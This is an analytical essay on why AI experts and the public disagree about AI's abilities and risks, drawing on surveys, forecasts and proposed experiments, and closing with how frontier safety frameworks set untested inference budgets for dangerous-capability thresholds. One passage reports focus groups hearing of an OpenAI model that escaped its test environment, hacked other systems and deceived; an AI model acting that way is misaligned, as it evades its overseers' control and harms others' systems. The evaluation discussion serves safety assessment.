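Karpathy made the best-known case for this view in the April 2026 post that Axios quoted. His evidence was his own social media feed, and he gave two causes. The first is that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let it shape their opinion too much. They laugh at made-up facts and at viral videos, such as those of ChatGPT's voice mode fumbling a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In Karpathy's view, people can learn little from free and outdated models about the newest agents, especially OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

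The other cause applies even to people who pay $200 a month. Karpathy called recent gains "peaky" because the largest ones are in highly technical work, while search, writing and advice have improved less noticeably. One reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, and an essay is much harder to grade. The other is that technical skills are worth more to business customers, and companies assign most of their staff to improving them.

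People who pay for the best agents and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research therefore see what most subscribers don't. They give a model a computer terminal and watch it finish work they would expect to take days or weeks. Karpathy said this group is the most prone to "AI Psychosis", and that it takes AI's abilities, rate of improvement and consequences for cybersecurity much more seriously. He concluded that the two groups are talking past each other, because both are right about what they have seen. The voice mode does fail at silly questions, and Codex can work for an hour restructuring a whole code base or finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

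Only the first cause, the use of old and free models, is about access. If it explains the disagreement, giving a history teacher a better subscription should change the teacher's mind. But if the second cause is right and the gains are mostly in technical work, the teacher could use a $200-a-month subscription to write lesson plans and notice little difference. The measurements of larger budgets fit the second cause well, since extra tokens helped with expert mathematics far more than with medical conversations.

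Karpathy also passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular in early 2026, may have attracted so much attention because it gave a large group of non-technical people their first experience of the newest agents. If so, access can change minds outside programming too, although people who install an experimental agent are probably more curious about AI than most.

### What the two groups have used

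The premise that experts and the public have different inference budgets is the easiest to accept, because in March 2026 few American adults paid for ChatGPT or had used an AI agent.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025. More than half of each group used chatbots in their free time. At work, fewer than 30% of the public group used any AI, while most practitioners used chatbots and specialised coding models. The respondents came from mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, so the percentages don't describe any wider population. But the pattern of similar use at home and very different use at work fits Karpathy's account.

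A small allowance can also cut off a task before the user sees what the model could do. Pam Dean, who now subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude, said of reaching a free plan's limit, "You're stuck in the middle of something and then you couldn't continue" (New England Public Media, 2026).

The evidence is weaker for the experts in opinion surveys. They usually include economists and policy researchers as well as engineers, and the surveys that compare them with the public don't report which plans or tools they use. A survey can count an economist on a free plan as an expert and a programmer who runs agents all day as a member of the public.

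### Whether people judge AI by their own use

People who use AI more rate it more highly. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens to compare AI with humans. On factual questions, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity. On all three, people who said they used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to say AI was better. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports the same trend in a sample of almost entirely users. Most of the few non-users had a negative opinion of AI's capabilities.

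Neither survey measured access tiers, so the results show that opinions rise with use, but not that they rise with budget. Use and budget can differ, since a person who asks a free chatbot forty questions a day is a heavy user, while someone who starts one ten-hour agent run each week may not be.

Many people also have opinions about what AI can do despite rarely using it. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, 51% of respondents said they used AI tools less than once a month or never. Yet only 20% were unsure how AI compared with professionals at creating software. Most of the others must have formed their opinion without watching an AI system write a program.

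Regular use doesn't seem to teach people much about how chatbots work, either. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45% of all respondents and 44% of regular users said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that chatbots can make things up (49% versus 52%). This doesn't show that users misjudge AI's abilities, since people can judge how well a tool performs without knowing how it works. But someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers has little reason to expect that more time would improve them.

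### What the two groups expect

The most direct comparison of beliefs comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. It includes AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. Using METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate, participants predicted the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 and the year in which a model would reach eight hours.

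| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 1 year 8 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 3 years 3 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 7 years 9 months |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 hours takes log₂(8 / 3.4), or about 1.2 doublings. The experts allow four years for this if "2030" means the end of that year. Because the calculation combines two medians, it may not match any one person's view.

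The public's date is seven years later than the experts', which is the direction the access argument predicts. But the groups nearly agree about 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so all three groups expected it to at least double within about eight months. They disagree mainly about how sharply progress will slow after that. If free chatbots had given the public a low opinion of current AI, the gap should already be visible in the forecast for 2026. One explanation is that participants who knew the current record started from the same number, which would hide any difference in their own experience.

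The superforecasters' views are even harder to explain by access. The institute selects them for their accuracy, and they have no obvious advantage in access over AI scientists and industry staff, yet they expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than those experts do. Their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 also rose the most over nine months, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. That scale measures AI's impact on society rather than its ability, but the pattern suggests that a habit of revising forecasts may matter more than early access to the best models.

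In the panel's first three waves, in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' on 71% of questions and more on 21%. The different kinds of experts hardly disagreed, even though some worked at leading AI companies and others were academic economists. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between them were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Few of the industry experts worked at the leading companies, so these comparisons could easily have missed a modest effect of insider access.

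The public group is also unusual because it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for their greater interest in forecasting. The gap between experts and typical adults may therefore be larger than the panel shows.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. Economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The public gave this scenario an average probability of 18.1%, higher than the economists' 14.0% and the superforecasters' 12.6%. For moderate and rapid progress combined, the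 public's 59.1% was close to the economists' 61.4%.

The conflict with the panel may come partly from the form of the question. People with no strong view tend to spread their probabilities more evenly, which raises the figure for the least likely scenario. The rapid scenario also includes household robots and prize-winning books, which go far beyond the software tasks on which experts have seen the most progress. The public sample was also hardly typical, since the survey took an average of eight hours to complete.

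The public sometimes rates current AI highly. In August 2025, YouGov found that 29% of adults thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and another 24% thought it was about equal. Many engineers at the time would have considered that too generous. So experts think AI can do more than the public does in many forecasts, including the one about long software tasks, but not always.

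### Occupation, trust and the media

Even where experts do expect more, access is only one possible cause. Occupation is the most serious alternative because it affects both what people can use and what they use it for. A software engineer is more likely to have an employer-paid plan, and also has problems that an agent can solve and tests to check the solution. Comparing users on paid plans with free users would therefore partly compare engineers with everyone else. Karpathy's second cause depends on this difference between engineers and other users, which a larger allowance wouldn't remove.

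People may also use AI more because they already trust the industry. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) presents a Morning Consult poll from May. The 18% of adults who use AI several times a day differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question. They trusted the heads of AI companies over Congress by 44% to 34%, while the public leaned the other way. A good coding session seems unlikely to produce that opinion. The sponsor, a forum, presented the results at its gala, which had funding from several AI companies, and most of the questions were about trust and policy instead of ability.

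Heavy users don't necessarily have the more accurate view. In the same poll, 58% of them had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. If the advice was wrong, many may never have found out, and their opinion of AI would have stayed high.

People who rarely use AI may get their opinions of it from the media. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) argues that media coverage gives people a broad but superficial picture of AI, and that they fall back on stereotypes when they lack information. Karpathy's example fits this explanation better than his own. Someone who laughs at a viral video of the voice mode is judging AI by another person's session, and a better subscription won't change which videos they see.

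Media exposure is difficult to separate from use, so an opinion that seems to come from using AI may come from reading about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 65% of heavy users had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI by early summer, compared with 26% of non-users.

Political loyalties can also change people's answers. YouGov found that Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to call AI smarter than the opposing party than to call it smarter than their own, even though their access to AI was the same for both questions.

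### What people mean by "can do"

Some disagreements about ability are about what words mean, so extra computing would not settle them. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 74% of the public strongly denied that AI models can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative, while other people expect intention or lived experience. Letting an agent write for ten hours instead of ten seconds would not give it more lived experience.

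Researchers disagree about the word "intelligent" too. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. More than 80% chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence, and between 54% and 59% thought current systems lacked each of them. But only 32% said the systems lacked the ability to solve specific problems in a familiar domain, so many researchers who did not consider the systems intelligent evidently thought they could do useful work.

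The survey took place just after the first reasoning models appeared and before long agent runs were common, so the same researchers might answer differently now. The 16.2% of researchers whose goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to think that such systems already existed. That could reflect greater experience with the best models or optimism about their own field.

"Can do" may also mean "does reliably". Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Someone with the more reliable system can still come away with the worse impression of AI. Suppose an assistant completes 90% of everyday errands correctly and a user gives it ten errands a week. If failures are independent, the user will see at least one mistake in about 65% of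 weeks. Now suppose an engineer's agent solves a hard problem in 30% of attempts. The engineer will get a solution about 97% of the time by running ten independent attempts and using a test that recognises success.

### Experts with the same access

Access doesn't settle the question, because people who run the best agents themselves still disagree about them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, test agents at the frontier and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This finding applies to the agents of 2026 and doesn't establish a permanent limit, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models and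 scaffolds.

Kapoor and colleagues agree with Karpathy that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the work. Karpathy stresses how much has changed in those areas, while Kapoor and colleagues stress how much work falls outside them. A person could see both a successful Codex session and a rejected research paper, accept both results as accurate, and still have to decide which is the better guide to AI's future.

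Karger and colleagues also found large differences within each group. The middle half of AI experts put the chance of slow progress from 16.5% to 60%, a much wider range than the gaps between group averages. Experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected such AI to arrive at different times. Better access could only help with the disagreement about timing.

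Some people who reject AI don't think it is weak. Axios calls them "resisters" and says they understand the technology and want no part of it. A survey that counts all opposition as doubt about AI's abilities would misclassify them.

### Whether experts overestimate AI

People with the largest budgets can also misjudge AI, although the access argument usually assumes they see it most accurately. Experts hear most about runs that worked, and those runs often had an expensive model, a skilled operator and an automatic way to check the answer. Someone who knew that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but not how many agents it took, might expect an ordinary subscription to produce original research.

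Company demonstrations make this mistake easier because the company chooses which results to publish. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses one such demonstration to argue for independent evaluation. Even an accurate price for a successful run leaves out the cost of failed runs and of the people who prepared the task.

There is no direct evidence that experts as a group overestimate AI for this reason, and some of their forecasts have been too low. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened in September 2026. In the spring survey, the median expert expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on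 8 May, before the survey closed. Experts may still overestimate how well AI handles ordinary work while underestimating how fast its best results improve. An expensive success is good evidence about how fast the best results improve, but not about how well AI handles ordinary work.

### An experiment that could settle it

No known study compares beliefs about AI's abilities across access tiers, or randomly assigns people to tiers and then measures their beliefs. The nearest experiment is *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which varied how people worked with Microsoft's Copilot and tracked changes in their beliefs. Average ratings of AI as a "thought partner" rose by 0.24 points in one group and 0.08 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone had Copilot, so the experiment can't show what better access does. The researchers also didn't measure beliefs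 until participants had completed a task, when the experiment might already have influenced them.

A better test would start by recording the beliefs of people in technical and non-technical occupations who don't pay for AI. Researchers would then randomly assign them to keep their current plan, get a paid plan, or get the same paid plan with help giving an agent a long task of their own. Comparing the two paid groups would separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. Another group could watch recordings of long agent runs, including failures, without getting any new access. If their opinions changed as much as those of the people who used the agents, exposure would matter more than personal use.

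The questions would have to be specific. The researchers could describe 100 tasks, state the budget and number of attempts for each, and ask people how many the best public model would complete. They could then run the tasks to see whether better access had made people's estimates more accurate or only higher.

Suppose experts expect the model to complete 60 of the tasks and the public expects 40. After two months, the public's average rises to 46 among people with a paid plan and to 41 among those without one. Access has added 5 tasks, a quarter of the original 20-task gap. If only half of the people with a paid plan ever opened an agent, and the plan had no effect on the others, the effect on those who opened one would be about 10 tasks. The people who never opened one would still matter, because a plan can't explain much of the real-world disagreement if people don't use it.

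Such a study wouldn't be very expensive. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Asking the same people before and after reduces that number. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64 between their answers on AI's expected impact. If beliefs about AI's abilities are equally stable, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.64², or 0.59, which leaves about 930 people per group. Two months of a $20-a-month plan for 930 people would cost about $37,000, not counting recruitment or running the tasks.

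A simpler first step would be for Epoch AI's monthly poll of American adults to ask what they think AI can do. The poll already asks how they feel about AI, how they use it and, if they use it for work, who pays for the service. The new question would show whether workers' beliefs differ by type of plan, but not whether the plan changed their beliefs or their beliefs led them to choose the plan.

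## Whether seeing stronger AI makes people more worried

In surveys, AI experts expect more good and less harm from AI than the public does. This doesn't fit well with the common argument that the public worries too little about AI because most people have only seen weak versions of it. If that argument is right, using a frontier agent should make a relaxed person more worried.

"Worried about AI" can refer to three different beliefs: how capable AI is or will become, how likely it is to do harm, and whether people can trust the companies and governments in charge of it. For harms that require powerful AI, the first two combine roughly like this:

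chance of harm = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance that it then does harm

Trust mostly affects how likely people think harm is if AI becomes capable. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, and sees a 10% chance that mass unemployment would follow if it could. A teacher puts the same chances at 40% and 50%. The engineer then sees a 9% chance of mass unemployment and the teacher 20%, although the engineer expects AI to be more capable. But if a demonstration raised the teacher's 40% to 80% and left the 50% unchanged, the teacher's estimate of mass unemployment would double to 40%. Seeing stronger AI could therefore worry each person more, even if a single survey finds that the people who rate AI most highly are the least worried.

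The formula also leaves out harm from AI that works badly, such as wrong medical advice. Seeing better AI should reduce that worry.

### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, compares the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 American adults. Pew surveyed the adults in August 2024. Most questions were about the next 20 years. The figures on confidence in companies come from eWeek's coverage of the same surveys.

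| Belief | Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| Benefit and harm | AI will have a positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% |
| Benefit and harm | AI will have a negative effect on the country | 15% | 35% |
| Benefit and harm | AI will cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| Benefit and harm | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
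| Trust | Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public are far apart on AI's benefits and harms but almost agree about trust. Their views on AI in elections are also close, though 61% of experts expect it to do harm there, compared with 50% of the public.

None of these questions measures what people know about AI's abilities. Even the productivity question is partly about whether AI will be useful. Pew also asked whether AI will think on its own, and the public was more likely than the experts to expect this. About 40% of adults believed it would happen within 20 years, while 48% of experts called it unlikely. So some of the public's fear may be about a kind of machine that many experts don't expect.

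Inference budgets can't explain much of this gap. Pew finished surveying the public on 18 August 2024, less than a month before OpenAI announced o1, so the gap existed before reasoning models and long agent runs. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women, and it seems unlikely that the women had so much less access to AI. Gender doesn't explain the gap between experts and the public either, since only 22% of men and 12% of women in the general population expected a positive effect.

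Pew Research Center found that experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. Experts in industry may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

### Use and worry

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Chatbot use was not consistently related to these answers.

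| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |

Young adults and people with upper incomes use chatbots at the same rate, but the shares giving negative answers differ by 15 points. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to expect a negative effect as those who had heard a little (39% versus 41%), and somewhat more likely to expect a positive one (20% versus 13%).

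Most respondents probably weren't thinking of long agent runs. When asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents.

The same survey shows that trust can change independently of beliefs about capability. Since 2024, the share of Democrats who lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has risen by 20 points to 74%, while the Republican share has fallen from 70% to 61%. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, which explains these shifts better than advances in AI do.

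In Britain, people who use chatbots regularly tend to worry less about them. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and published the results in July 2026. Of those surveyed, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. People who used chatbots at least weekly scored about 19 points higher than others on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), after adjustment for age, gender, education and politics.

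Regular users' odds of being worried were also 0.35 times those of everyone else. Since 70% of participants were worried overall, that would mean roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of the rest were worried. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and 93% had used a chatbot, a much higher share than in other British surveys. Worried people may also have avoided AI, which could explain the difference even if using AI doesn't reduce worry.

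The best evidence that seeing stronger AI makes people more worried is that worry has grown as AI has improved. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* compares four polls between August 2023 and January 2026, in which the share of Americans who see AI as a risk grew among men, women, graduates and non-graduates. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows the trend continuing in September. In November, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five recent surveys, all of which found more negative views than positive ones.

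But news about AI has changed as well as AI itself. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings, and people may have been reacting to those. Chatbot use also grew over these years, which should have reduced worry if using AI made people much calmer. Either something else outweighed that effect, or regular users were calmer to begin with.

### Experiments with exposure

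Experiments can separate the effect of using AI from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain in July 2023, all with ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated text. Participants then answered questions about AI, their jobs and social policy.

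The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. On average, ChatGPT had no effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, but women and men responded differently. Among women, 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it feared losing their job to someone better with technology. Among men, the figures were 8% and 10%. The ChatGPT group also supported government training programmes more. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people felt safe themselves but expected others to need help.

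The experiment is good evidence that a short, useful session with a chatbot improves people's attitudes, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't show how a stronger AI would affect those attitudes, because it compared the ChatGPT of 2023 with no AI at all, on tasks that left the human in charge. Someone who watches an agent finish a week's work may see it as a replacement rather than an assistant that helps with emails.

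*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, a survey from November 2026, found that developers who use agents more are neither more nor less worried about relying too much on AI, a concern shared by 58% of all respondents. They are also less likely to dismiss AI coding as hype, more likely to trust the agent over themselves, and more willing to take risks for a larger payoff. The survey can't establish cause, because developers who already trusted agents may have chosen to use them more.

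Telling people that powerful AI is coming has had little effect. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions. Different groups saw a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable. Support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. The result suggests that a forecast can fail to worry readers because they don't believe it, which a live demonstration might avoid.

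Arguments about danger have more effect. According to Neuroscience News, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that texts about existential threats increased fear of those threats, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then discussed the argument with him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

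The median overstates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and it moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median estimate AI researchers gave in 2023. The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Respondents also had to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which largely removed trust as a factor in their answers. Most importantly, the audience heard an argument and didn't watch an AI system do anything, so the result provides little evidence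 about the effect of seeing stronger AI.

Newer studies also rely mostly on words. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered an experiment with 1,500 people in June, but its videos explain how technology can replace or assist workers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard about a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The consultancy concluded that a story including this incident could win support for safety rules among both conservatives and liberals, but it was testing persuasive messages, and the incident was only part of the story. The randomised trial of access tiers proposed earlier could fill this gap if it also included separate questions about harm and trust.

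### What a small budget hides and reveals

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, 960 Americans, nearly all of them AI users, read short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. When the researchers asked what could go wrong, 28% of answers mentioned poor-quality output and 27% mentioned made-up facts, but few mentioned malicious use. The researchers attribute this to users' own experience with bad answers. The scenarios may also have contributed, because most of them put participants in the user's position, and few people imagine themselves using a chatbot maliciously.

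People do worry about misuse when asked about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. compared 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

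Using AI on a small inference budget reveals little about what a well-funded attacker could do with it. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Someone who asks a free chatbot about hacking may get a refusal or a short script, and neither shows what an agent could do in a run that long. People may therefore worry a great deal about misuse while thinking mainly of scam emails.

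In Pew's comparison, the public expected job losses more often than experts did, even though the automation of long tasks is just as hard to see from a chat window. The groups also disagreed about which jobs were at risk. Experts were more likely to expect fewer truck drivers (62% versus 33%) and fewer lawyers (38% versus 23%), while the public was more likely to expect fewer teachers (43% versus 31%). The survey took place in 2024, so the experts can't have based these views on today's agents. Watching an agent work for hours might affect which jobs people worry about more than it affects how much they worry.

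People can experience AI companionship on a small inference budget because conversation uses few tokens. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of weekly users in Britain turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five adults under 30 in the United States did so. A free user who talks to a chatbot every night may understand the risks of emotional dependence better than an engineer who uses agents only for programming.

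Ordinary use also shows people errors and overreliance, but they don't always trust AI less as a result. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people used chatbots with added prompts about possible risks. They rated the answers as less consistently correct than before, but their overall trust in chatbots didn't change correspondingly. The study was small, and because it compared one period with the next, other things may have affected the ratings. Some of the errors people notice are specific to weaker models or small inference budgets, and a person who sees only those may worry about problems that better systems have already reduced.

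### Misleading demonstrations and misleading failures

Showing everyone the most powerful agents wouldn't necessarily give them a more accurate view of risk. A dramatic demonstration proves that something can happen, but not how often. Suppose an agent does something alarming in 1% of its runs. Anyone who records 300 runs has a 95% chance of capturing it at least once, and people who see only the alarming run can't tell whether the rate is 1% or 100%. Campaigners have as much reason to pick out frightening runs as companies have to publish impressive ones.

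Everyday failures, such as the voice mode's trouble with the car wash, mislead people by making AI look harmless. When the risk is a rare but disastrous attack, underestimating AI is a more serious mistake than overestimating how often agents misbehave, because one successful attack may be enough to cause a disaster.

Failures can also be a reason to worry. If a chatbot invents a fact, the user gets a wrong answer, but an agent with access to someone's email and bank account can act on its mistake before anyone notices. This risk grows as people give unreliable systems more to do, and those who conclude from a silly answer that AI is too stupid to be dangerous overlook it.

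## At what budget a company should test for dangerous capability

Leading AI companies try to catch dangerous abilities before release by following a safety framework, a published policy that ties test results to precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes the usual parts in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A company identifies severe risks, such as major cyberattacks, and defines a capability threshold for each. It then tests whether its models have reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if they have and could otherwise enable serious harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and lists capability thresholds as a common element.

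Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets main thresholds, called critical capability levels, and a lower alert threshold for each one because Google can't test continuously. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Google studies a model more closely if it passes the alert threshold. If the model reaches the critical level, Google adds safeguards such as safety training, account monitoring and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An internal body must then judge the remaining risk acceptable before the model goes on sale.

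### A threshold without a budget

A hypothetical company sets its threshold at a 50% success rate on a set of cyberattack tasks. Its new model succeeds 20% of the time at $100 per task, and its success rate rises by 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in spending. The last column assumes prices fall 13-fold a year, the average rate Epoch AI estimated.

| Budget per task | Success rate | Cost of the same result a year later |
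|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | about $8 |
| $1,000 | 35% | about $77 |
| $10,000 | 50% | about $770 |

The company tests the model at $100 per task and clears it because it scores 20%, which is below the threshold. Yet anyone who spends $10,000 per task has a model that meets the company's own definition of dangerous. A claim that the model has reached the threshold is therefore neither true nor false unless it specifies a budget.

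Repeating the $100 test every year wouldn't help much. As prices fell, the same test would show about 37% after one year and 53% after two. The company would therefore learn of the dangerous capability nearly two years after a buyer with $10,000 per task could have used it.

The number of attempts matters too. If each $100 run has an independent 20% chance of success on every task, four runs give a 59% chance of at least one success, so an attacker passes 50% for $400. If the model always solves the same fifth of the tasks, more attempts don't help. The table suggests something closer to the second case, because a hundred independent $100 runs would almost always succeed, while one long $10,000 run succeeds only half the time. A company that wants a testable threshold therefore has to state the number of attempts and the scaffold along with the budget.

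AISI gives a similar illustration for real cyber tests. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold that matters for risk decisions. That is a gain of about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, slightly more than the invented model's.

### What the companies specify

Neither Google's current framework, from April 2026, nor Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets a numerical inference budget for tests. Both companies describe the people they are worried about, and they mention cost in a few places.

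| Threshold | Whose abilities the model would raise | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | None |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | None |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Anthropic itself | Replaces all its researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5" |
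| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | None |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Not specified | None |
| Google DeepMind: automated AI research | Any Google team working on AI capabilities | Roughly the same total cost as the team |

The thresholds for automated research are the clearest about money. Under Anthropic's rule, if its researchers cost $1 million a year each, AI that could replace them all for $4 million each would meet the threshold, but AI that needed $20 million each would not. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI dramatically sped up progress in the field. A cost condition is easy to write for research because the company knows its own payroll. It is harder to write one for weapons because some attackers couldn't hire the necessary expert at any price.

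Anthropic's description of the well-funded team still implies a budget. If the team spends $2 million on AI and has 20 design problems to solve, it can spend $100,000 on each, a thousand times as much as the invented company's test.

Google comes closest to dealing with the budget in its rules for elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance on a test. It tries to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it also tests the systems people are likely to build with the model. Google's staff decide how much is "appropriate". Google also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than it does, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

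Google treats cost as part of the risk in its cyber tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several major attacks, then asked how far AI could reduce it. The invented model succeeds 50% of the time at $10,000 per attempt, so each success costs about $20,000. Under Google's approach, that would be alarming if skilled people charge $200,000 for the same step, but of little interest if they charge $5,000.

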